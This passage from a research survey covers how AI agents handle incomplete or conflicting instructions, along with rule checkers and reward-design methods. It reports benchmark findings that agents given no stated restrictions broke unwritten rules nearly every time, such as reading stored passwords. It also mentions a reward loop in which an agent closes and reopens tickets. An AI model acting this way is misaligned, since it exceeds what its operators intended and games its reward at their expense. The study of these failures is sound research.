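An agent can compare two conflicting instructions, or an instruction and the existing code it conflicts with, but it may have nothing to compare when an instruction leaves something out. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting access rights for a folder, and wrote each in a complete version and six faulty ones. The faulty versions, which GPT-5.6 Sol helped to draft, left out or blurred the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the restrictions on what the agent could do. Five models from the DeepSeek, GPT and GLM families ran every version in four agent programs, for 20,160 runs.

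The last column of the table shows the estimated results if someone had answered the agents' questions. When an agent asked for information, the researchers replaced that run's result with the average result for the complete instructions.

| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both | Did both, if questions got answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
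| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions unclear | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Without a goal, the agents usually failed, but they asked questions often enough that answers would have helped considerably. Without the restrictions, they finished as many tasks as before but broke the unwritten rules nearly every time, and they seldom asked. A missing restriction is therefore harder for the agent or its user to notice than a missing goal, because the agent can still finish the task.

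The zero in the last row is partly a result of how the researchers built the tasks. They supplied tools that could reach protected information or exceed the restrictions, so an agent had a chance to break any rule that the instructions left out. In real work, leaving out a rule would often make no difference. An agent also can't be expected to obey a restriction it has no way of knowing about. A careful person might hesitate before some of the forbidden acts, such as reading stored passwords, but others were wrong only because the person who wrote the instructions didn't want them done.

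No experiment so far has used omissions that people without technical training made in their own instructions. The closest is a simulation, Li, Cao and colleagues' *PersonaCUABench* (2026), in which GPT-5.6 Terra played 44 invented people, including retired people with a secondary education and young people with little money. It rewrote 74 web tasks, such as ordering food or booking a stay, in each person's words, leaving out some requirements and adding others. Nine models carried out the requests and could ask the simulated person up to five questions per task.

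The average share of requirements the agents met fell from 69% with the original wording to 44%. The share was 50% for simulated experts and 40% for simulated older people. The models asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every four runs, and only 24% of them were about a requirement the person had left out.

Omissions explain only part of the fall. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent worked on something the person had asked for and still got it wrong. In another 11.2%, the agent stopped because the person wanted it to, for instance to confirm a price before sending an offer, which the scoring counted as a failure. The study used a language model to play retired people, so it can't show how retired people themselves write.

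### When a question is worth the interruption

Agents ask too few questions even when researchers give them a tool for asking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removed information from programming and database tasks or made it unclear. With complete information, models solved 75 to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. They solved 4 to 24% when they had to decide for themselves when to ask a person.

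Telling a model to ask more questions is a crude remedy. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models given this instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. In the simulation with invented people, requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not fully make up the loss in completed work. *HiL-Bench* warns that using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

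A question is worth asking when p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of interrupting someone who knows the answer. Suppose a customer asks for $50 back after 45 days, the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the owner would refuse, and two minutes of her time are worth $2. The expected loss from paying is 0.2 × $50 = $10, so the agent should ask. For a $5 refund, the expected loss is $1, so it should pay without asking.

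The agent has to think of the time limit before it can estimate p. If it never considers that the order may be too old, it in effect treats p as zero and pays the refund without asking, however large the amount. This is probably why agents in *AM-Bench* asked so few useful questions when a restriction was missing.

Approval rules require no estimates. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that an agent get explicit approval for every action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders. This is too broad for a shop, because every refund and every reply to a customer is visible to an outsider, and the owner set up the agent to avoid dealing with each one. An approval threshold, like her $100 limit, reduces the interruptions but lets through all the late refunds below it.

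In these simulated experiments, the person who gives the task also answers questions about it. The owner's refund agent has a further difficulty, because it talks to the customer, who doesn't know her policy and would benefit from a generous answer. To get a useful answer, the agent has to ask the owner, who may be asleep. But one answer from her can settle every later case if somebody adds it to the instructions. Asking is therefore much less of a burden for a rule that the agent will apply hundreds of times than for a single errand.

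### How far a capable model can help

More capable models handle some faults better. In *ConInstruct*, open models with fewer than 7 billion parameters were poor at finding conflicts that the larger ones found easily, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned conflicts more often than GPT-4o did. A capable model can also apply a stated order of priority, at least when there are only a few rules to rank.

Models that were better at completing tasks did not cope better with faulty instructions. In *AM-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when instructions were complete, but ranked fourth and fifth on average when they were faulty. When the restrictions were missing, these two models completed about 6 or 7 percentage points more of the tasks than with complete instructions, but broke the unwritten rules in all of the additional ones. In *PersonaCUABench*,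 when simulated people reworded the tasks, success rates fell by about the same proportion for models that had done better with the original wording as for the others.

So a more capable model may find the conflict between the shop owner's two refund rules, particularly if she tells it to look. It can't find her unwritten 30-day limit that way, but it could infer that a limit may be missing and ask her. In these experiments, the models tested, which included several released in the second half of 2026, seldom asked about a missing restriction.

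## Trials of methods that check the rules alone

A program can check rules before an agent acts on them, so nobody has to rely on the agent to notice a conflict. The program needs rules with fixed meanings and a description of the devices or tools they control, but no information about what the person who wrote the rules wants. Researchers and software companies have built such checkers for household rules and for rules about what software may do. They wrote most of the test rules themselves, so the trials show how checkers deal with known faults but don't show how many faults they would find in rules written by someone without technical training, such as a shop owner.

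### How a program checks a set of rules

The first three of the four household rules below come from an example in *Supporting End-User Debugging of Trigger-Action Rules for IoT Applications* (Manca, Paternò and colleagues, 2019), and the fourth is invented.

1. If the time is after 9:00, open all the windows.
2. If the time is after 21:00, close all the windows.
3. If it is raining, close all the windows.
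4. If the doorbell rings and the clock reaches 21:00, turn on the porch light.

The program first checks the form of each rule. Rule 4 joins two events, which almost never happen at the same instant, so the program rejects it. This check needs only a list of which triggers are events and which are states.

It then compares the remaining rules in pairs. Two rules conflict if they control the same device, their actions exclude each other, and both conditions can hold at once.

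| Pair | Do the actions exclude each other? | When do both conditions hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | After 21:00 | Conflict, for example at 22:00 |
| 1 and 3 | Yes | After 9:00 in the rain | Conflict, for example on a wet morning |
| 2 and 3 | No, both close the windows | After 21:00 in the rain | No conflict |

In the example, a householder called John limits rule 1 to the hours between 9:00 and 13:00. This removes the first conflict, which arises only after 21:00. He removes the second by having the windows open only on sunny mornings, but then they stay shut on dry, cloudy mornings. Adding "and it is not raining" would also have removed the second conflict, and only John knows which condition he prefers.

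A program can't try every possible time or amount of money. It uses a solver instead, which either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Let c₁ and c₂ be the conditions of two rules. The solver can then answer three questions:

- Can c₁ and c₂ both be true? If so, and the actions exclude each other, the rules conflict.
- Can c₁ be true at all? If not, the first rule never runs. The Home Assistant lights that waited for a time both after sunset and before sunrise had this fault.
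- Can c₁ be true while c₂ is false? If not, and both rules do the same thing, the first rule never matters. An extra rule that closes the windows when it rains after 21:00 adds nothing to rule 3.

To find chains, the program draws an arrow from one rule to another whenever the first rule's action causes the event that triggers the second. It then follows the arrows, and if they lead back to a rule it has already visited, the rules form a loop. As with the help desk's reward loop, the program can do this only if somebody has specified what each action causes.

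### What people do with the warnings

*Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) describes EUDebug, a rule editor modelled on IFTTT that includes such checks. The editor represents the rules as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places, with a place for each trigger and each action. When an event happens, a token appears on its trigger, and the rule moves the token to its action. If the action causes another event, the token moves to that event's trigger. When several rules share a trigger, the program copies the token so that all of them run.

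EUDebug represents rules as a Petri net. It places a token on the trigger of the rule that the user is writing and notes every action the tokens reach. A built-in catalogue sorts actions into classes by their effect. For example, setting a thermostat to "Home" and setting it to 25°C both raise the temperature, while "Away" lowers it. If two of the actions control the same device or service, EUDebug flags them as redundant when their effects are in the same class and inconsistent when they are in different classes. It finds loops by searching the net. It doesn't handle conditions, so it would not suit rules like "if the door opens while the stove is on".

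Fifteen university students with no programming experience tried EUDebug. Each entered 12 rules that the researchers had written, which together produced five problems. EUDebug highlighted each problem, and the student decided whether to save or discard the rule that had caused it.

| Problem | Students who discarded the rule | Students who gave a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| On arriving home, one rule turns the kitchen lamp on and another turns it off | 14 | 14 |
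| Leaving work locks the office door, which arms a camera, which unlocks the door | 15 | 11 |
| On arriving home, one rule turns the lamp on and another makes it change colour | 3 | 13 |
| Playing a song posts a tweet and saves the song, and saving the song posts another tweet | 13 | 13 |
| A photo passes from the phone to Dropbox, to Facebook and back to the phone, without end | 12 | 9 |

The program found all five problems, so the trial tested whether people understood its warnings, not whether they could find or repair faults themselves. They mostly did, but chains, in which one rule triggers another, were harder. All 15 people discarded the rule that unlocked the office door, but four of them had looked only at that rule and objected that the door should stay closed. They had not noticed that locking the door triggered the rule.

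Most of the students kept the colour-changing lamp, and nearly all of those who did gave a good reason. One said the colour didn't matter as long as the lamp was on. EUDebug correctly detected that the two commands overlapped, but the overlap was harmless for these students.

Students could also step through a simulation of the rules. Five of the seven who did this for the photo loop explained it correctly, compared with four of the eight who didn't. These numbers are tiny, and the students chose whether to use the simulation. For inconsistencies, those who used it did slightly worse. Corno and colleagues had no comparison group without EUDebug, and no student was writing rules for their own home.

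Manca and colleagues, at the Italian National Research Council, did compare results with and without a tool. Their program, ITAD, finds conflicts by comparing rules in pairs, the same method that produced the table of window rules. It treats "all lights" as including the living-room light, and it reports no conflict if the user has given one of the rules a higher priority. The user can also describe a situation, such as a rainy evening, and see which rules would run. A "why not" button highlights the part of a rule that keeps it from running.

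The 20 participants were mainly administrative staff at the researchers' institute and their friends. None was a professional developer, though some could program a little. They received ten prewritten rules and three descriptions of how the house should behave. For each description, they wrote down how they would change the rules, then edited the rules with ITAD.

| Fault in the rules | Correct without ITAD | Correct with ITAD |
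|---|---|---|
| The rule applied at too few hours | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| The rule treated a state as an event, and an event as a state | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Two rules conflicted | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In the second task, the blinds should close whenever the temperature rises above 30°C on a Sunday. One of the rules opened the blinds at the moment Sunday began if it was already that hot. Without ITAD, 16 people corrected only the action, which left a rule that would close the blinds at midnight. A check of the rules alone cannot identify this as an error, because somebody might want the blinds to close then. ITAD's simulation could show participants that the rule would not run on a Sunday afternoon, but only if they thought to try that situation, and 12 of the 20 still failed with ITAD.

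The conflict was easier because ITAD displayed it. One rule turned off a light when an elderly person took fewer than 30 breaths a minute, and the other turned it on when they took more than 25. Any single threshold between 25 and 30 would have removed the conflict. Participants knew to use 28 because the task description gave that number.

These gains are probably somewhat larger than the benefit of ITAD itself. All participants worked without ITAD first, so their second attempt also benefited from practice. They could also test their edits in the program, but on paper they had to get the answer right without testing it.

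### Checking what an agent is allowed to do

Amazon runs similar checks on rules for AI agents in an AWS service that translates English sentences into Cedar, a formal language for access rules. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a language model writes the Cedar rule, and the service checks it in two stages. The first confirms that the rule refers only to tools and parameters that exist. The second turns the rule into a formula and searches for conditions that can never hold and rules that allow or deny everything. If the service finds a fault, it uses the result to guide a correction.

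AWS gives an example of each kind of fault. A rule that allows refunds when the customer's tier is both gold and platinum can never apply, because a customer has only one tier. The rule's writer presumably meant "or". Another rule allows a bulk discount on orders of at least 100 items or of fewer than 100, so it allows the discount on every order.

Another check examines all the rules together when someone attaches them to the gateway through which the agent reaches its tools. For example, one rule might permit refunds below $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so the permission never takes effect. The service refuses to attach rules with such errors and describes the problem. A prohibition that covers only part of a permission is instead an ordinary exception, and AWS recommends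 writing exceptions this way.

The same analysis can compare two versions of a set of rules. In AWS's example, a shop gives a discount on orders of 50 items or more unless they contain limited-edition products. Somebody then changes the exception so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the longer exception looks stricter. The analysis shows that the new version is more permissive, but only the author can judge whether she wanted that.

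AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the checks as a way to find rules that are "overly permissive" or "overly restrictive", but its examples cover less than those terms suggest. A rule that allows refunds up to $5,000 doesn't allow every refund, so it would pass even if its author had meant $500. AWS's list of common mistakes includes a rule that lets certain users change insurance coverage but omits the conditions that the policy is active and covers liability or collision. The checks AWS describes wouldn't stop this rule, because it is valid Cedar and the missing conditions can't be found by checking the rule alone, just as the shop owner's 30-day limit can't be found by checking her two lines.

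The shop owner's conflict would also disappear when her rules were translated into Cedar, which can permit or forbid an action but can't require one. "Refund premium customers at once" could become only a permission, and the approval rule would become a prohibition on unapproved refunds above $100. If a premium customer asked for $150, the prohibition would override the permission. The service would have no reason to report a problem, since this looks like an ordinary exception, but the owner may have wanted premium customers to skip approval.

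### Errors in the translation

AWS says its checks significantly improve the accuracy of the generated rules, but gives no figures. Independent researchers have measured translation into Cedar, but with their own software rather than Amazon's service. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) used 200 cases with a known correct policy. When a language model wrote the policies directly, 132 of them (66%) allowed exactly the right requests.

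Their own system, AutoCedar, got 178 right (89%) with the same model. It splits the requirements into small pieces, and a reviewer, either a person or another language model, approves each piece before the system writes the policy. A solver then checks the whole policy against the approved pieces and, if the policy fails, returns a request that it decides wrongly. Amazon's service also has checks that direct generation lacks, so the 66% doesn't measure how well that service works.

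One of their examples shows why a solver can't catch every misreading. A musician writes that band members may download any track on her new album. A translation might give each user a role and let anyone whose role is "band member" download the tracks. Members of any other band could then download them too. Later checks use the same list of roles, so they can't find the mistake. The reviewer has to notice it when approving the vocabulary.

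Tests that a program generates from its own translation have a similar weakness. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) translated access statements from a research dataset into Rego, another formal language for access rules. Their program accepted 389 of 485 statements, and 371 of the resulting policies compiled. Of these, 98.9% refused a request that they should refuse, but only 82.2% allowed one that they should allow. The policies deny everything by default, so even a rule that never applied would pass the refusal test.

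The program wrote its policies and tests from the same reading of each sentence, so a misread sentence could produce a wrong policy and a test that the policy passes. The tests also raised false alarms. When a simpler program wrote the tests, the share of the same policies that passed the permission test fell from 82.2% to 62.1%. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate test writing from policy writing.

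A better check compares the formal rule with the sentence its author wrote. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a step in which a language model decides whether the sentence states the rule. The researchers inserted 650 errors, such as a wrong actor or a permission turned into a prohibition, and the model found 94.6% of them. Real errors can be harder to catch. The most common one in the researchers' own translations was recording a permission or duty only as a statement that one thing belongs to another, which left the model no rule to judge. A fixed check written for this error flagged 11 sentences, 10 of which contained errors.

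This check needs only the author's words as evidence of intent. It could show the shop owner, for example, that a translation had changed her $100 limit.

### Why prose is harder to check

Many operators' instructions never become formal rules, so a checker has to work on the prose itself. Dos Santos and colleagues had a language model look for conflicts in 100 developers' instruction files. It flagged 28, of which 16 were real, so its precision (the share of its reports that were right) was 57%. Precision was above 80% for the three other kinds of fault it looked for. Dos Santos and colleagues call the lower figure for conflicts understandable to some extent, because identifying contradictory instructions is a more complex task.

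Precision also depends on how common the fault is. The 12 false alarms came from the 84 files without a confirmed conflict, so the model wrongly flagged about one in seven of those. If only five files in a hundred had conflicts, and the model found them all, the same false-alarm rate would lower its precision to about 27%.

The result is a weak guide to what the best current models could do because the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model. Nobody searched the other 72 files for conflicts the model had missed, so the share of conflicts it found is unknown.

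Formal rules are easier to check because their terms have fixed meanings. In Cedar, two conditions on the refund amount refer to the same number, so a solver can compare them for every possible value. In prose, the checker has to decide whether two sentences concern the same situation and whether one is an exception to the other. Suppose a shop tells its agent to keep replies under 50 words and to explain the refund policy in full whenever it refuses a refund. Whether these instructions conflict depends on how long the policy is and what counts as a full explanation.

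If a solver finds no conflict between two Cedar rules, then no request exists on which they conflict, whereas a language model may miss a conflict in a page of prose.

### Checking rules against a stated property

Rules can be free of conflicts and still fail to do what their author wants. Model checking can find such failures if the author states a property, something that should always or never be true. The checker models every state the system can be in and every event that can change it, then searches for a sequence of events that breaks the property.

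In *AutoTap* (2019), Zhang, He and colleagues give the example of someone who wants the window closed whenever it is raining. She writes "if it begins to rain, close the window". Of the four combinations of weather and window, only an open window in the rain is forbidden. Her rule closes the window when the rain starts, but if somebody opens it again during the shower, nothing closes it. The checker reports this sequence.

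The property is G(raining → closed) in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, where G means "at every moment". AutoTap can also write the rules that satisfy it:

- If it begins to rain while the window is open, close the window.
- If the window opens while it is raining, close the window.

The window may still be open for an instant before the second rule closes it. A rule that kept the window shut whatever the weather would also satisfy the property, so AutoTap looks for changes that don't prevent any permitted behaviour.

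Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, in *Automated Generation of LTL Specifications For Smart Home IoT Using Natural Language*, assume that ordinary users can't write formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). AutoTap instead lets users fill in templates such as "[state] should never be active while [state]". To design the templates, AutoTap's developers asked 71 people who owned smart devices to write ten properties each for an imagined house, and found that seven templates covered nearly all the answers. About a quarter of the participants had a degree or job in computing or technology.

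In a second study, 78 people each expressed seven assigned behaviours using either AutoTap's templates or an ordinary rule editor. For each of the 14 behaviours tested, a larger share of the template users expressed it correctly than of the rule-editor users. AutoTap then produced working rules for 157 of the 158 sets of correct properties, so software can do most of the remaining work once somebody has stated the right property.

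When users have to state a property, the result depends on how well they express what they intend. If the person with the window forgets to mention that it should stay open while she is cooking, AutoTap will give her rules that provably shut it. The properties people state also depend on how they are asked. Half of the 71 people saw four examples before writing their own. Properties with no condition, such as "my thermostat should never go above 75 degrees", made up about 65% of the answers from those who saw no examples and 29% from those who did. A shop owner who doesn't think of her 30-day limit when she writes her rules may not think of it when she fills in a template either.

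## Trials of methods that find out what the author meant

Most people find it easier to judge a case than to think of every condition in advance. The shop owner who forgets her 30-day refund limit while writing rules would probably object if she saw her agent refund a six-month-old order. Several methods therefore show the author what her agent would do, ask her about a particular situation, or have her choose between two outcomes. Her response is new evidence of what she wants, so these methods can find errors that checking the rules alone could not confirm.

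Researchers have tested these methods mainly with specialists in reinforcement learning or with simulated authors, which are programs that answer according to a known aim. The trials therefore show how well a method works when the answers are good, but seldom whether someone without technical training, such as a shop owner, would give good answers.

### Test runs, questions and suggestions

Palekar and colleagues, who collected the nine kinds of household error, also proposed several ways for a platform to check a rule with its author, but did not test any of them.

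One proposal was to let people try out a rule in a simulated home. Someone with a rule that turns on a camera when the house is empty at night could simulate leaving late and coming back, and might notice that the camera keeps recording after she returns. Other researchers have built simulations into their tools, but people who used Ayalew and colleagues' robot interfaces or the ITAD debugger still made many errors. A simulation exposes an error only if someone runs it in a situation that triggers the error.

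A platform could instead choose a situation and ask the author what should happen in it. For a rule that locks the doors after 8 pm, Palekar and colleagues suggest the question "If it is 9pm, should the door be locked or unlocked?" If the author answers "unlocked", the rule differs from what she wants. A question about a refund on day 45 would reveal the shop owner's missing time limit in the same way.

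Palekar and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to find a small number of questions that are likely to expose errors. Suppose refund requests can differ in ten yes-or-no respects, such as whether the customer is premium and whether the order is more than 30 days old. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of request. A platform could start with a request that the owner would approve and change one respect at a time, which takes only ten questions, one of which would reveal the missing time limit. This shortcut would miss preferences that depend on two respects together, such as accepting late requests from premium customers only. The platform also has to know that the age of an order might matter, which it can't learn from rules that never mention it. It might learn this from the dates in the shop's order records or from other shops' rules.

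A platform could also draw suggestions from other people's rules, such as the missing rule that turns the lights off again. It could offer a narrower version of a rule, for example one that turns on the lights in an occupied room only in the evening. The author can decline either suggestion, but she has to understand it to judge it, and some participants in Zhang and colleagues' debugging experiment rejected every correct repair that the software offered. A suggestion may also be unnecessary, because many homes use several platforms and the rule that turns off the lights may already exist in another app that the platform can't access.

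Too many questions and suggestions lead to prompt fatigue, in which people stop reading what a program asks them. Cobb and colleagues studied 28 IFTTT users who had about 26 rules each, and a program flagged 57% of the rules as possible security problems. Each user would have received about 15 warnings, perhaps two or three of them about a serious risk. Fatigue does more damage when the platform asks questions than when it gives warnings, because a person who clicks "yes" to dismiss a question gives the platform false evidence about what she wants, and the platform will treat it as her considered answer.

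### Checking a reward against a ranking

Questioning someone about a reward function is harder, because the points for one event mean little without the points for the others. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) compares whole courses of behaviour instead. A person ranks several examples from best to worst. A program then adds up the points that the reward function gives each example, ranks the examples by their totals, and measures how well the two rankings agree. This measure is called the trajectory alignment coefficient.

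Their illustration is a self-driving car that gets 10 points for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. In one of the four examples, the car drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points.

| Behaviour | Person's rank | Average points | Rank by points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drives safely | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| B: stays parked | 2 | 0 | 3 |
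| C: drives, with a 10% chance of crashing | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D: crashes | 4 | −50 | 4 |

The person's order is A, B, C, D and the order by points is A, C, B, D. Four examples make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on all of them except B and C. The coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so here it is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other. The full formula also allows for ties:

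(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in points, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

The disagreement also shows that the penalty for a crash must be raised above 90 points for the risky car to earn less than the parked one.

Muslimani and colleagues proved that the coefficient stays the same if someone multiplies all the rewards by a positive number. It also stays the same if someone adds a potential-based bonus, which can't reward an agent for going in circles, as long as the examples in each pair start from the same situation. A reward function therefore doesn't score lower because of these changes, which leave the best policy as it was.

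A high coefficient doesn't rule out a serious fault, because every pair counts equally. In the example, the optimal policy is to drive safely, which is what the person wants. The misplaced pair matters only when perfectly safe driving is impossible, because the car then takes the risk when it should stay parked. If the two rankings disagreed about A and B instead, the coefficient would still be 0.67, but the car would never leave its parking space.

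The choice of examples also matters. Muslimani and colleagues recommend examples that differ widely in behaviour, because a reward function may look sound in one kind of situation and fail in another. In the simple game used in their experiment, the coefficients from 12 examples closely tracked those from 1,200. But if all the shop owner's examples involved recent orders, she could rank them perfectly and still not discover that the time limit was missing.

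The eleven participants had all done research in reinforcement learning, so the experiment didn't test people without technical training. They worked with the game in which an agent has to eat often but can't eat when thirsty, and repeatedly chose the better of two ready-made reward functions. Most of the functions came from the experts whom Booth and colleagues had tested, or were rescaled versions of those experts' functions. When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also saw the coefficients, they were right 93% of the time, and a chart of the two rankings raised this to 95%. They chose in about half the time with the coefficients, but the difference was not statistically significant, and these times don't include ranking the examples. The researchers generated the "expert"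 ranking from the game's true score, so it had none of the mistakes or changes of mind that a person's ranking might have.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder task, in which 11 other practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. This time one of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips by eye. Five participants could see how many points their weights gave to each clip in a pair. The other six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on the second group's rewards landed on the target 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the first group. The paper reports the difference as statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

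The first group had enough information to find every disagreement with the expert, but it did not have the coefficient, a single number to improve. Participants who had the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained reward models to increase the coefficient directly, so a person only has to make the comparisons.

### Building a reward from the author's choices

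A program can use comparisons to write a good reward function as well as to reveal a bad one. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a process for non-experts. The author lists what she wants and keeps asking why each item matters. For example, the reason for both "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" is "minimize time", which the program can measure as the duration of the trip. Asking why could make authors less likely to reward each step of a job, a common habit in the experiments on goals and rewards. It might also remind the author of something she forgot. If the shop owner explains that managers approve large refunds to keep losses down, she may realise that late refunds cost her money too.

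The program then selects the measurements that are easiest to collect and together cover everything on the list. It can leave out an outcome if it measures everything that causes that outcome, which works only if the author has named every cause. At the help desk, closed tickets are easier to measure than customer satisfaction. If an author named closed tickets as the only cause of satisfaction, the reward would be for closing tickets, and the agent could again close and reopen the same one forever.

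To set the number of points, the program shows the author two made-up outcomes, and she picks the one she prefers. The reward for an outcome is the sum of its measurements, each multiplied by a weight. This is written w·x, where x is the list of measurements and w is the list of weights. If she prefers outcome A to outcome B, then w·(x_A − x_B) ≥ 0, which rules out every set of weights that would give B a higher reward.

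Suppose the shop owner's reward has a bonus for each prompt refund and a penalty for each large refund made without approval, and the program starts with a range of 0 to 64 bonuses for the size of the penalty. The first question is whether she would accept one large unapproved refund for 32 prompt refunds. If she says no, the penalty is worth more than 32 bonuses, and the next question raises the number to 48. Each answer halves the range, so six answers narrow it from 64 to 1. With more terms, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of terms, R the size of the starting range and ε the error the author will tolerate.

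An owner who wants to prohibit unapproved payments would refuse all six offers. The program would conclude that the penalty equals between 63 and 64 bonuses, so an agent that could gain 100 prompt refunds by making one unapproved payment would make it. Six refusals in a row strongly suggest that no number of bonuses would change her answer, but the method as Shi and Knox describe it has no step for acting on this.

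Shi and Knox guarantee that a person's answers will never conflict, because the program never asks about a choice that earlier answers have already settled. But if the person misreads the first question and answers wrongly, the program permanently discards the correct weights, and no later answer can contradict the mistake. Repeating a few questions would catch some of these mistakes but would reduce the efficiency that Shi and Knox designed the method for. They have not yet tested the method on people.

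A month later, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published a related method and tested it in simulations of three tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and controlling self-driving cars on a highway. The method doesn't require running an agent to produce examples, which would be slow or dangerous in such settings. Two language models, one playing the person with a stake in the result and the other a facilitator, discuss what could matter and write a short list of measurements with a plausible range for each. A program then invents pairs of outcomes by picking values within those ranges. For the pandemic, it might pair few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more under looser rules. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two measurements, to make choosing between them easier.

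In the experiments, software made these choices instead of people. In one set, a formula chose according to a reward function that the researchers treated as correct. In another, a language model chose after reading a description of the aims, which a second model had written to resemble what a careful person might produce. For an insulin task that put the patient's health first, a reward function that a model wrote directly from such a description had an average alignment coefficient of 0.27. The new method reached 0.85 with the same description. It did better than writing the reward function directly in most comparisons, but worse in one of the highway tasks.

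The main results used 1,000 or 2,000 choices generated by the formula. At ten seconds each, 1,000 choices would take a person nearly three hours. Some of the invented outcomes could not occur in reality, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is an open question whether people can judge them sensibly. The language model that compares outcomes from a written description can make this many choices quickly, but it can't account for a condition that the author left out of the description.

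### Treating the written reward as a clue

A reward function is some evidence of what its author wants, even if the function is wrong. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, assumes that the author chose the rewards with certain situations in mind. The rewards should lead to good behaviour in those situations but may be a poor guide to what the author wants in others.

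Let v be the weights she wrote and w the weights that would express what she really wants. Let φ(v) be the average amount of each thing she might care about when an agent follows v in the situations she had in mind. The probability of w, given that she wrote v, is then

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

P(w) is how likely w seemed before she wrote anything, and w·φ(v) is how good the resulting behaviour would be if w were what she wanted. A higher β means that she chooses a good reward function more reliably. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(u)) over every reward function u she could have written, and it makes the probabilities of her possible choices add up to 1.

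Suppose the shop owner gives her agent points for every refund. A late refund may be worth +1 to her, the same as a prompt one, or −1, and the agent initially assigns each value a probability of 50%. If she had only recent orders in mind, φ(v) contains no late refunds. Both values then fit her choice equally well, so the probabilities stay at 50% and the agent has reason to ask her before it pays a late refund.

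Suppose the situations she had in mind included one recent order and one late one, and she could have written a reward for refunding both or only the recent one. She wrote the reward for refunding both. With β = 1, the probability that she values late refunds rises to e/(e + 1), or about 73%. With β = 3, it is about 95%. That is reasonable if she thought about the late order. If she overlooked it, the agent is now 95% sure of something false, and assuming she is more careful makes it more confident in the mistake. The method can recognise an omission in a situation she never considered, but it treats an oversight in a situation she had in mind as deliberate.

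An author can also choose rewards that would make sense if the world worked as she thinks it does. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who confuses them will reward the wrong switch. Any reward function that worked would look wrong to her, so Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that it makes no sense to search for her "true" reward function. Their example depends on her being able to reward only the pressing of switches, because rewards attach to actions and the agent can't act once it reaches an end. If she could reward the agent for reaching the safe end, her mistake about the switches would do no harm.

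Their method tries to identify her expectations, meaning the states she expects the agent to reach or avoid. It works out which policies would be optimal under her reward function if the world were as she believes it to be. A state that all of these policies visit may be one of her goals, and a state that none of them visits may be one she wants the agent to avoid. The program then looks for a plan that reaches the possible goals and avoids the other states in the real world. If it finds none, it asks her about the states that prevent such a plan.

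For example, the owner of a household robot gives it points for reaching the kitchen quickly but none for staying out of the nursery, because she believes the nursery door is always locked. In fact the door is open, and the shortest route goes through the nursery. No optimal policy in the house she imagined goes through the nursery, so the program treats the room as possibly forbidden. It takes another route if there is one, and otherwise asks.

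Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on five kinds of small grid, with simulated users who always answered correctly. The program asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the type and size of grid, with the most on a grid of 121 squares. It never broke an expectation. They compared it with a simplified form of inverse reward design, which broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The simplified form left out the calculation of probabilities and could not ask questions, so this result is weak evidence about the original method.

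The perfect record also depends on the program having an exact model of the author's beliefs, which it would seldom have. If the model wrongly includes a belief by the robot's owner that the nursery is open, every policy that is optimal under her modelled beliefs goes through the nursery. The program then removes the nursery from the places to avoid, adds it to her possible goals, and sends the robot through without asking her.

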